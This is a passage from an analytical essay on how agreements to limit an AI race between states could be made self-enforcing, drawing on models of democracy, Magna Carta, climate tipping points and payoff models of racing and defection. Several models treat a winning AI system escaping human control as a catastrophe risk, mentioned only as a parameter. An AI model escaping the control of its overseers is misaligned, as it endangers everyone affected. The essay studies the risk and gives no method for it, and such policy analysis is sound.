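Citizens may also disagree about a breach because each sees only a small part of what the government does. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) uses this problem to explain why democracies need elections, and why the threat of revolt can't make a ruler govern well without them even if it is enough to make the ruler hold them.

In Fearon's simplest model, a ruler divides an amount each year and keeps whatever the citizens don't get. Everyone sees how the ruler divides it, and enough protesters can remove the ruler. Suppose the amount is 100 and the ruler values next year's income at 0.9 times this year's. Seizing everything brings the ruler 100 once, while keeping 10 every year is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9), which is also 100. So the citizens can get up to 90 a year without an election.

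If each citizen sees only their own share and small protests go unnoticed, the ruler can cut off citizens one at a time, because none of them can rouse the others. Fearon shows that citizens then get nothing in any equilibrium without protests. Scheduled elections solve this problem because everybody can see whether the government has held the vote on time. If it hasn't, each citizen knows that the others know, and they can protest together. The election results also combine what individual citizens know about how the government has treated them.

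Elections also help when citizens can't tell bad government from bad luck. Suppose that even under an honest ruler, one year in five goes badly by chance. Without elections, citizens have to revolt after every bad year, because otherwise a ruler could steal and blame bad luck. With elections, they can vote the ruler out instead, and they need to revolt only if the ruler refuses to go. An agreement between states could use fixed dates in a similar way. If a government has to admit inspectors on an agreed day, other states can see whether it did, and they can respond to a suspicious finding with an inspection before they retaliate.

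Fearon sees gradual erosion as the weak point. An elected ruler can buy a television station, ban one opponent and pad the vote in a few districts, without any single step being serious enough to provoke mass protests.

Outside observers can make such fraud easier to see. *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Marinov and Hyde, 2014) argues that leaders in new democracies have little reason to hold clean elections if the losers will accuse them of fraud anyway. Credible observers help citizens unite against real fraud and discredit false accusations by losers. The paper finds that the pattern of protests after elections fits this argument. But governments often choose whether to invite observers, so observed elections may have differed from others to begin with.

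Evidence from Armenia's 2003 presidential election partly avoids this difficulty, because observers went to polling stations more or less at random. Fearon cites Hyde's finding that in the first round, the incumbent received almost 6 percent less on average at the stations observers visited. This suggests that observers reduced fraud or made it harder, but it does not show that they helped citizens coordinate.

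Observers can also disagree. Daxecker and Schneider's *Election Monitoring* describes how three international organisations judged Kazakhstan's 2004 parliamentary elections. The Council of Europe and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe reported serious irregularities, while the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, took a more favourable view. A government accused of breaking an AI agreement would likewise look for friendly inspectors to contradict the hostile ones, so the parties would do well to choose a single inspection body in advance.

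### The two fates of Magna Carta

King John of England taxed his barons heavily to pay for failed wars in France. In 1215 they rebelled, took London and forced him to accept a charter limiting his power. John disregarded it, and within about 90 days the country was back at war. He died the next year. The regents of his nine-year-old son, Henry III, revised and reissued the charter in 1216 and 1217, and Henry issued the final version in 1225. Later kings confirmed it many times.

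Leeson and Suarez attribute the different outcomes to their three conditions:

| Condition | Charter of 1215 | Charter of 1225 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and public limits | No. Key clauses were vague, and few counties received copies | Yes. Officials removed or clarified those clauses and had the text read out in county courts |
| Mutual benefit | No. The barons extracted it by force and could seize the king's property | Yes. The king granted it in return for money to defend his lands in France |
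| Inclusion | Yes. It benefited barons, clergy, knights and towns | Yes |

The vague clauses in the 1215 charter concerned what the two sides disagreed about most. John had to return property he had taken "unjustly" and abolish "evil customs" in the royal forests, but the charter did not define either term. John and the barons each thought the other side was breaking its promises. The revisers dropped the clauses on property, and in 1217 a separate Charter of the Forest set out detailed rules.

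Chapter 61 of the original Magna Carta let the barons choose 25 of themselves to judge whether the king had complied. If they decided he had not, they could seize his property. No medieval king would have accepted this freely, and King John had good reason to escape it once he was strong enough. The reissued charters left this clause out. Removing the main enforcement clause may have made the charter easier to enforce, because the king had less reason to break it.

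A single case can support the theory only weakly. Clarity and mutual benefit improved together, so the comparison can't show whether either alone would have been enough. The king also changed, from John, an experienced ruler with a grievance, to Henry, a child whose regents needed peace. Leeson and Suarez knew the outcome when they judged which conditions each charter met, and they do not claim a complete explanation.

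Some details also don't fit this account well. The 1216 charter had already dropped the most troublesome clauses, but the rebels rejected it. They accepted a similar one in 1217 only when they were close to defeat, so military pressure helped produce a version that lasted. The final charter did not bring permanent peace either, since barons went to war with Henry again in 1264.

### One leading power and many other states

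The model applies most directly to a world in which one country leads in AI. The leading country corresponds to the ruler, and the other countries correspond to the groups of citizens. The leader might abuse its position by breaking an agreed limit or exploiting its advantage over the others. They can respond with measures such as sanctions or export bans, but these are costly to them and have little effect unless enough countries take part.

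The leader's best strategy is then the one the students discovered, which is to offer some states cheap access to its chips and models and threaten to cut off any that join a protest. The favoured states will join only if they believe they could be the next victims. The experiments suggest that private consultation would help, especially if those states commit themselves before a breach. But a leading AI power would probably be better than the students at finding out what the others had said.

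Leeson and Suarez observe that most citizens can't credibly threaten to stop dealing with a bad ruler, because they would have to emigrate. States have an advantage here, since one state can stop trading with another without moving.

States can't easily depose a leading power, which makes joint resistance a weaker deterrent. In the payoff table, a joint challenge reduces the ruler's payoff from 6 to 0, so a chance of joint resistance above 25 percent is enough to deter the abuse of one group. If a joint challenge left the ruler with 4, the chance would have to be above 50 percent. If it left the ruler with 6 or more, even certain resistance would not deter the abuse. Sanctions that only inconvenience the leader would therefore not deter a breach, however many countries joined. The leader's technology may also keep improving during a dispute, so a coalition strong enough to punish a breach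 this year might be too weak a few years later.

Clear rules matter as much in an AI treaty as in a constitution. If a treaty bans "irresponsible" AI development, the leader's allies can always claim that no breach has occurred. Breaches of a ban on training runs above a stated size would be harder to deny, but developers learn to do more with the same computing power, so the parties would have to revise the limit.

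### Two rivals and no third group

The United States and China do not fit this picture well, because each is strong enough to race and neither rules over the other. An agreement between them has no third group to coordinate, so if one country breaks it, the other has to respond itself. This is the repeated prisoner's dilemma again, in which the threat of racing can deter both sides from breaking the agreement if each can detect a breach in time. A written limit still helps them agree on what counts as a breach. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion about new democracies, where the old elite and the democrats must each be able to punish the other for breaking their bargain.

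Grossman (2002), in *Constitution or Conflict?*, worked out when two parties who repeatedly dispute how to share something can settle the dispute without fighting. A constitution sets a contest, such as an election, and caps what the winner may take. Either party can abandon the constitution and fight instead, in which case the victor takes everything and both suffer losses from the fighting. The cap has to satisfy both sides, because the loser of the contest will fight if it is too high and the winner will ignore it if it is too low.

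Suppose that the prize is worth 1 in each round, that the parties are equally likely to win a fight, and that they value the next round at 0.8 times the current one. If fighting reduces each party's payoff by 0.1 a round, any cap from 0.6 to 1 will hold. If the reduction is 0.06, the cap must lie between 0.76 and 0.80. At 0.05, no cap works, and the parties fight. A constitution is harder to sustain when the parties are unequal. If one party would win 90 percent of the fights, the reduction must be at least 0.1 for any constitution to hold, compared with about 0.056 for equal parties.

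Grossman concludes that a constitution can replace conflict only if neither party considers the dispute too important relative to the cost of fighting, and neither has too great an advantage. He cites the Southern states' secession in 1861 as an example of failure. Compromises over slavery had held for seventy years before conditions changed.

For AI, the equivalent of fighting is an unrestrained race. Two governments that fear a catastrophe will regard the race as costly, which makes an agreement easier to sustain, but a government that expects to win decisively will want to race. Grossman assumes that the parties can reverse the result of each round in the next, and that their chances in a fight stay the same. This simplification is a serious problem for AI, where a lead could make the next lead easier to gain. Terms that both governments would keep while they are evenly matched may stop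 working once one pulls ahead.

### Shared institutions and early failures

One objection is that constitutions last because of the institutions around them, and rival states share few of these. A president who breaks the law faces judges, civil servants and soldiers who belong to the same state. Even a ruler who ignores the courts needs officials to carry out orders. Dragu and Polborn (2021) show that officials who deliberately delay illegal orders can make a lawful policy the better choice for the ruler. The officials have a coordination problem of their own, since how much a ruler loses by breaking the law depends on how many of them resist.

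Courts and the separation of powers can't fully explain why constitutions hold because, as the legal scholar Levinson (2011) argues, something must also stop politicians from overriding those institutions. At some point, people have to support the rules because they expect others to do so. Treaties can rely on the same kind of expectation, but far fewer people are in a position to obstruct a breach. An official might leak a secret violation or refuse to take part in it, but this would probably be more dangerous for a Chinese official than for an American one, so this protection could be much weaker on the Chinese side.

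The United States under the Articles of Confederation is an example of largely independent states sharing only a weak central government. Mittal, Rakove and Weingast describe how the states neglected their obligations and pursued their own interests, while Congress depended on them for money and had almost no means of enforcing its measures. The Americans solved this by creating a stronger national government in 1787, which the United States and China will not do to make an AI agreement work.

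Constitutions also have a poor survival record. Alberts and colleagues estimate that about half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within sixteen years. If the risk were the same every year, about one in five would fail within five years and more than a third within ten. These figures don't apply directly to treaties, which ask less of governments but have fewer institutions behind them. A country whose constitution fails can usually write another, but if an AI agreement failed because one side had secretly gained a decisive lead, the other might have nothing left to bargain with.

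## What a state gains by defecting in an AI race

The more a government expects to gain from winning an AI race, the harder it is for an agreement to restrain it. That gain depends on how much the government values victory, how likely it is to win, how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be, and how far ahead or behind it is. Several models show how these quantities interact. In one, a government that fears catastrophe enough will hold back, but in another it will race no matter how much it fears catastrophe.

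### When fear leads to restraint

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that might develop superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically relevant work. Each state chooses once whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, which would ruin both sides. A state that pauses and still wins faces no such risk. One state always wins, even if both pause, so a pause is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban.

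The payoffs depend on four quantities:

- **The capability gap (Δ)** is the leader's head start. It is 0 when the two states are level.
- **The winner's advantage (W)** runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- **The cost of catastrophe (K)** is what each state loses if the winner's system escapes control. At W = 1, a state with a K of 2 would accept up to a one-in-three chance of catastrophe to turn certain defeat into victory.
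- **Uncertainty (σ)** makes the result of the race harder to predict. The higher it is, the less a head start or extra speed helps.

Suppose that the states are level, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A state that races while the other pauses has an 82 percent chance. The payoffs from mutual restraint (C), a breakout that nobody answers (T), a race by both (R) and restraint while the rival races (S) then depend on K:

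| K | C | T | R | S | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma, so both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Assurance game, so both race or both pause |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Both pause, whatever each expects of the other |

The paper's appendix derives the values of K at which a state changes its mind. Let P be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and let B = 0.15 / σ be the boost from racing. The cooperation threshold is the lowest K at which a state pauses if its rival does:

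K = (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1.

The unilateral-break threshold is the lowest K at which it pauses even if its rival races:

K = (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

With the values above, the cooperation threshold is 1.59 and the unilateral-break threshold is 8.86. A government with a K of 1.59 would accept a 39 percent risk of catastrophe to avoid certain defeat, so even fairly reckless governments could keep a mutual pause. But they would need to trust each other, because at a K of 2 a state should pause only if it is at least 79 percent sure that its rival will. Pausing becomes risk-dominant only above a K of about 2.9.

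The unilateral-break threshold is much higher because pausing alone lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 percent, as the rival keeps racing and will probably win.

### Why a close race is dangerous

The thresholds change when one state is ahead. The table gives the values of K that lead to each outcome when W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

| Gap (Δ) | Leader's chance if both do the same | Both race | Depends on trust | Only the follower races | Both pause |
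|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never | Above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 73% | Below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | Never | Above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | 88% | Below 1.35 | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |
| 0.3 | 95% | Never | Never | Below 3.93 | Above 3.93 |

When the states are nearly level, each can greatly improve its chances by racing, and each knows that the other can too. When the gap is 0.3, however, racing while the follower pauses raises the leader's chance of winning only slightly, by less than four percentage points, and exposes it to the risk of catastrophe. The follower can raise its chance from 5 to 18 percent by racing while the leader pauses, so it races unless K is at least 3.93.

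With a wide gap, therefore, one state tends to race instead of both. The leader pauses anyway, which removes the need for trust, but a mutual pause is possible only if the follower fears catastrophe more than it would need to at parity. The formulas also suggest that the worst case is a gap of about 0.13, not exact parity. Racing is then the only outcome over the widest range of K. At that gap, the leader can't yet ignore the follower, and the follower already has more to gain from racing.

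Two changes make restraint easier. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning (W = 0.7), the cooperation threshold at parity falls from 1.59 to 0.81. If σ instead doubles to 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.76, because racing then gives a state a smaller advantage.

The 15 percent risk is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers. The median forecast of human extinction is often around 5 percent, but between 38 and 51 percent of over 2,700 researchers surveyed saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster as bad as extinction. The cooperation threshold at parity would be 2.93 with a 5 percent risk and 0.58 with a 30 percent risk. The model uses the same number for the danger of racing and for the speed it brings, so it can't represent a race that becomes more dangerous without also becoming faster.

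*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that governments' perception of K is rising. It cites the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the declaration 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit that November, and the AI safety institutes that followed. A poll also found that 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. This is evidence of concern, but K compares catastrophe with defeat, and we can't tell from this evidence how a government would choose between the two. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that the Trump administration has declared that it aims for "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want.

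### When fear makes no difference

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a later stage of the race, when each of two rivals must decide whether to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. Let V be the value of AGI to the state that deploys it first, π the chance that it is safe, D the damage that each side suffers if it isn't, and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

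- for the first to deploy, πV − (1 − π)D − I;
- for the other, −(1 − π)D.

Both sides suffer the expected damage, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose V is 30, π is 0.8, D is 100 and I is 10. The first state to deploy gets 24 − 20 − 10 = −6, and the other gets −20. Both would prefer that neither deployed, which would leave each at 0, but going first still beats going second by 14. If D is 1,000, the payoffs are −186 and −200, and the difference is still 14.

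Tan calls the range of V in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". When D is 100, the region runs from a V of 12.5, where going first becomes better than going second, to 37.5, where deployment breaks even. When D is 1,000, the lower end stays at 12.5 and the upper end rises to 262.5. Greater danger therefore widens the range in which states act against their own interests. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so it has less reason to attack the more destructive a war would be.

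Fear can even speed up deployment. If a government believes that its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, going first lowers the expected damage by a tenth of D. The advantage of going first then rises from 14 to 24 if D is 100, and to 114 if D is 1,000. Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race, unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

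Tan proposes two such changes. The state that deploys first could post collateral and forfeit it if it deployed a system without independent safety certification. Or it could promise the other side a share of the gains, which would have to be 40 percent in the example with a D of 100. Both are doubtful between rival states. No authority stands above the United States and China to hold the collateral, and if the winner does dominate its rival, the rival cannot make it share.

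### What happens when a state waits

The two models differ mainly in what they assume will happen if a state holds back. Tan assumes the rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster, so holding back does not reduce the danger. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state that pauses makes a risky system somewhat less likely to win, and if both states pause, the risk disappears. Tan draws the same contrast with a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the states choose before the race begins and can settle on mutual restraint. Tan instead treats the race as already under way and the rival's acceleration as given.

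A small change to Tan's example shows that the size of the disaster, D, matters a great deal once a state's restraint can influence its rival. Suppose that if one state waits, there is some chance that the other also waits and nobody deploys. When D is 100, waiting is better than going first if that chance is above 70 percent, but when D is 1,000, it only has to be above 7 percent.

An agreement is therefore most useful before either side believes the other is committed to racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China have reached that point. They do not see secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race, and at least in public, China does not obviously act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with an all-out race.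 But President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Rendall and colleagues warn that such talk could push China into racing. If each government came to believe the other would never stop, Tan's model would describe their choice well, even if the belief had been false at first.

### How good the odds have to be

Suppose that two states have already reached an agreement and are keeping it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their study of AI chips with built-in controls, ask how likely a state would have to be to win before it broke such an agreement. They set the value of the agreement at 1 and the value of both defeat and catastrophe at 0. Let U be the value of winning, d the chance of catastrophe in the race that follows, and w the chance that the first state to defect wins that race if it avoids catastrophe. The agreement is stable if

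U × (1 − d) × w < 1.

In the paper's main example, winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the agreement, and the chance of catastrophe is at least 10 percent. The main text concludes that the agreement holds if the defector's chance of winning is at most 75 percent. The appendix gives the more accurate limit of 74 percent, since 1 / (1.5 × 0.9) is 0.741. At 75 percent, a defector could expect 1.01 times the value of the agreement, a very slight gain. The result holds only if 1.5 is the maximum, as in the appendix, but the main text describes it as the minimum.

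The table gives the highest chance of winning at which the agreement is still stable.

| Value of winning (U) | 10% chance of catastrophe | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 83% | Any |
| 2 | 56% | 63% | 83% |
| 3 | 37% | 42% | 56% |
| 5 | 22% | 25% | 33% |

An evenly matched state has about a 50 percent chance of winning even if its rival responds at once. If the limit is below 50 percent, rapid detection can't keep the state from defecting, because it would gain even by starting an open race. When U is 3, the limit is below 50 percent unless the chance of catastrophe is at least a third.

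The value of winning is therefore the crucial assumption, and Aarne and Petrie have little evidence for it. They estimate that U would be between 2 and 10 for a government that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, and near 1 for a government content with what it has. They chose 1.5 as a reasonable balance. U could easily be higher for a government that sees AI as the key to world leadership.

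The appendix also overstates how well fear of catastrophe can protect an agreement when winning is worth a lot. It says that no chance of victory would tempt a state to defect if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 / U, but its own condition puts the limit at 1 − 1 / U. If U is 5, the chance of catastrophe must exceed 80 percent, not 20 percent.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to other people than be destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth 0.4 instead of 0, the 74 percent limit would fall to 65 percent, because a defector would lose less if its breakout failed. Fear of defeat therefore helps hold an existing agreement together, since a state that breaks it may lose the race, but once a race has begun, the same fear can push states to take more risk. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than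 Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

The design of an agreement mainly affects w, the defector's chance of winning. If inspectors detect a breach quickly, the other state can start racing almost immediately, and w stays close to 50 percent. Aarne and Petrie compare this with an agreement in which the chips block forbidden uses. If one state secretly found a way around those controls, its rival's chips would still be locked when the race began. They conclude that an agreement based on inspection would probably be more stable, provided that no state could gain a decisive lead within hours.

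### Whether a lead would last

A high value of U assumes that the winner can turn a lead in AI into lasting power over its rivals, which strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first country to develop AGI would necessarily gain this advantage. If AI advances in many small steps, a country may be only one or two steps ahead of its rival, while dominance might require a lead of fifteen. Military power also depends on producing large numbers of weapons such as drones, and better software alone can't do that.

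A state that is behind can keep the lead small by training its own model on the leading model's answers or by stealing that model. When Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote, AI companies' security was generally at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, and only level 5 would keep out the most capable states. A state that feared subjugation by the leader might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

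The main counterargument is that AI could speed up its own development. Each generation would help build the next, so a lead of a few months might quickly become enormous. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably already visible, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that no government stayed in control of the technology. That would reduce the leader's chance of a usable victory without making its rival any safer.

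Experts also disagree about whether AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent. Some fear that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or make missile defence reliable. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat even efforts directed by a superintelligence. If a country behind in AI can still threaten nuclear retaliation, W is below 1 and the prize is smaller.

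Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use simple payoffs to show how the argument changes the game. They suggest that advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 3 if both sides show restraint, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone shows restraint. The dangers of a race lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, and doubts about lasting dominance lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

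That is true only in the strict sense. If the rival restrains itself, both choices now yield 3, and if the rival races, racing yields 1 and restraint 0. Racing is never worse than restraint and is better if the rival races, so a state would have to be certain of its rival's restraint to expect no loss from its own. If racing while the rival restrains itself yielded 2.5, the state would need to be only 67 percent sure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only as a ranking, and they add that racing makes a rival more likely to race, which the table omits. Even so, doubts about dominance may not lower the payoff from a breakout enough to make an agreement secure.

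Governments will also act on their beliefs about dominance, whether or not those beliefs are right. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars because they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. An agreement could fail for the same reason if one government thought the other was close to a decisive breakthrough, even if that breakthrough would have given it only a brief lead.

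### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Climate researchers have studied a related problem, in which countries must avoid crossing a tipping point that would bring disaster to all of them. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that the threat of the disaster can enforce an agreement to avoid it. If a country knows where the tipping point is and that its own emissions would push the world past it, it has a selfish reason to limit them.

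In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how uncertainty affects this reasoning. They divided 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, of which the first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest €1 each. Each chip contributed earned every member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the students made non-binding pledges of how much they would give.

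Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. The others knew only that it lay in a range around 150, with every value equally likely, and learned the exact number after contributing. Theory predicts that cooperation collapses once the range is wider than about 16 chips. An expensive chip costs its giver €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, withholding one chip raises the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. That is an expected loss of €1.50, so the chip is worth giving. If the range is 20 chips wide, the expected loss is only €0.75, less than the chip costs, so a selfish player keeps the money.

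| Threshold | Result in ten groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Eight avoided disaster | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Four were sure to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One group reduced the risk, by 7% | 18% |

Cooperation broke down almost exactly where the theory predicted. The students could have afforded to prevent disaster. Even with the widest range, each would have finished with €30, including a separate €20 endowment, if everyone had contributed all 20 chips, compared with €16 if nobody had contributed. Promises also lost their value as the range widened, because the students no longer had a reason to keep them.

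*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), an earlier paper by the same two economists, found that uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not have this effect. An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing no threshold.

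For AI, the threshold would be the level of capability at which people lose control of a system or can use it to cause mass harm. If governments knew that level, each would have a strong reason to stop short of it, even if the other cheated a little on other matters. But because they don't know it, each further step seems to add only a little danger and bring a definite advantage. The students knew the range in which their threshold lay and the odds within it, but governments know neither.

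A worse disaster would make the uncertainty matter less. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, cooperation should have survived a range of uncertainty of up to 158 chips, wider than any in the experiment. Two governments that both expected the disaster to be extinction might therefore hold back even if they knew little about where the danger begins.

AI is harder than the experiment in other respects. A generous student could make up for a selfish one, but if one state builds a dangerous system, the other can't make up for it by holding back. A student who kept a chip only saved a euro, whereas a state that goes one step further than its rival may also gain a military advantage. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the danger point is too uncertain to deter countries, they need to create their own penalties, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which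 protects the ozone layer.

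## Punishments that states would carry out

The simplest penalty between two rivals is for one to abandon an agreement when the other breaks it. If A breaks the agreement, B starts racing too, and A loses the benefits of mutual restraint. This threat deters A only if A cares enough about those benefits, and only if B will still be able and willing to race after A breaks the agreement.

### The price of a breach

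Take again two states that restrain until one breaks out, and then race for good. Complying brings a state C every year, while breaking out brings it T in the first year and R in every later year. With δ again as the weight on next year's payoff, complying is at least as good if

C / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δR / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

With C = 2.5, T = 3.2 and R = 1.0, this gives the 0.32 mentioned earlier. If breakout were more tempting, with T at 5, a state would need a δ of at least 0.63. If states feared the race more, with R at 0, a δ of 0.22 would be enough.

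Permanent racing is a harsher penalty than these payoffs require. One year of racing lowers A's payoff by 1.5, while the breakout raised it by only 0.7, so a single year would deter any state with a δ of at least 0.47. When states can gain more by cheating, longer punishments are needed to deter them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) show this with a trade example in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* Without a treaty, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if a cheat faces two periods of high tariffs. But even the threat of permanent high tariffs can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cut gets deeper. An ambitious limit on AI could be impossible to sustain for a similar reason.

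### When punishment comes too late

The threat of racing assumes that B can still catch up. Let q be the chance that a breakout is decisive, so that A keeps its lead for good and B can no longer punish it. A then gets T every year. If the breakout is not decisive, A gets R from the second year on, as before. A complies if

C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[qT + (1 − q)R],

which is the same as

δ(1 − q) ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

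A chance of decisive success therefore has the same effect as impatience, because it makes A care less about the punishment. The table shows how patient A has to be.

| Chance that a breakout is decisive (q) | Lowest δ at which A complies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 |
| 25% | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.80 |
| Above 68% | None |

Even a government with a δ of 1, which would care about next year as much as this one, would defect once q exceeded 0.68. This figure is only illustrative, because Gan invented the payoffs and nobody has measured q. The limit falls if victory is worth more than T. A winner that no longer had to spend 0.8 a year on racing would get 4.0 a year instead of 3.2, and a government with a δ of 1 would then defect once q exceeded 0.5.

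Tan in effect sets q close to 1 for a state that builds AGI and keeps control of it. In a nuclear standoff, a state can still retaliate after a first strike, and fear of retaliation keeps both sides from striking first. Tan assumes that a state with AGI would dominate its rival in every domain, so the rival could not retaliate.

Others think dominance would be harder to achieve. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that AGI would not automatically make either the United States or China dominant. A state with AGI would still need to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. If the study is right, q is lower, and B has some time to respond, provided it can restart its own development quickly enough.

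### The temptation to forgive

Even if B can punish A, it may not want to. Suppose that A breaks out for a year, B finds out, and A apologises and offers to return to the agreement. If B carries out its threat to race permanently, each side gets 1.0 a year. If B accepts the offer, each gets 2.5. Neither side can gain by giving up the race alone, so the threat is credible in the usual sense. But both gain by giving it up together, and two governments can negotiate an agreement to do so.

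A can foresee this. If it expects forgiveness, it can break out for a year, gain 0.7 and then go back to 2.5. B gets only 0.6 in that year. If A can do this repeatedly, B has little reason to stay in the agreement.

In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1997) therefore requires a self-enforcing treaty to be renegotiation-proof, meaning that after a breach, the states that have to punish it must not all prefer to overlook it or agree on a milder response. Permanent racing fails this requirement, but a strategy called Getting-Even can meet it. Under Getting-Even, a state restrains itself unless it has defected less often than the other state so far.

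After A's one-year breach, A has to hold back for a year while B races. B gets 3.2 that year, more than the 2.5 it would get by forgiving A, so it prefers to carry out the punishment. A gets 0.6, and then both return to the agreement. The punishment lowers A's payoff by 1.9, which deters A from breaching if δ is at least 0.37. A must also be willing to accept the punishment. If it raced instead, it would gain 0.4 that year but face the same punishment a year later, so it accepts if δ is at least 0.21.

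Getting-Even also differs from the better-known Tit-for-Tat, in which each side copies the other's last move. If a state cheats for twenty years and then stops, its rival resumes cooperating after one year of good behaviour under Tit-for-Tat. Under Getting-Even, the state must hold back for twenty years while its rival does as it likes. In Barrett's model, two patient states can always sustain full cooperation this way, but three may not be able to.

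The difficulty for AI is that A would have to stand still while B races. This may be reasonable if B only makes up the ground it lost during the breach. But B might pull so far ahead that A could never catch up. If the chance of this exceeded 79 percent, and A would then get 0.6 every year, even a perfectly patient A would rather race forever than accept the punishment.

A punishment that benefits the punisher also gives it a reason to look for breaches. Each time A accepts an accusation, B gets 3.2 for a year instead of 2.5. No court decides whether the accusation is true, so A may suspect a pretext and refuse to accept it. The treaty could reduce this danger by fixing in advance what counts as a breach and how long the other side may suspend its obligations.

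### Suspension, tariffs and chips

Governments could punish a breach of an AI agreement by suspending their own obligations, restricting trade or cutting off chip supplies. Once a breach has happened, the punishing government would want to impose some of these penalties more than others.

**Suspension** is the penalty in the examples above. If both sides race, both will want to stop, so the threat is weak. If the violator goes back to restraint while the other side races, the threat is much stronger, but the violator has to cooperate in its own punishment. Suspension also affects countries that have done nothing wrong, because a renewed AI race would endanger every country. Ronald Mitchell, whom Downs and colleagues quote, made this objection to retaliatory breaches in general. Suspension makes even less sense for safety testing, because a government that stopped testing its own models in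 protest would put itself at risk first.

**Trade measures** are usually costly for both sides. A tariff on the violator's goods raises prices at home, and the violator may respond with its own. A government concerned with its whole economy will be tempted to lift the tariff as soon as the violator promises to comply. But the domestic firms it protects will want to keep it, so it may last longer than is good for the economy as a whole. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) observes that governments seldom use sanctions to enforce treaties because they are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions help keep many countries in the treaty, which is a different task from punishing one powerful rival.

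**Chip restrictions** slow down the violator's AI development, so a government worried about falling behind has a strategic reason to keep them in place. But they can also hurt the country that imposes them. According to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, the American chipmakers Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell have earned more revenue from China than from the United States, and their trade association warned that export controls could harm the industry without making the United States safer. China can also retaliate with its own export controls.

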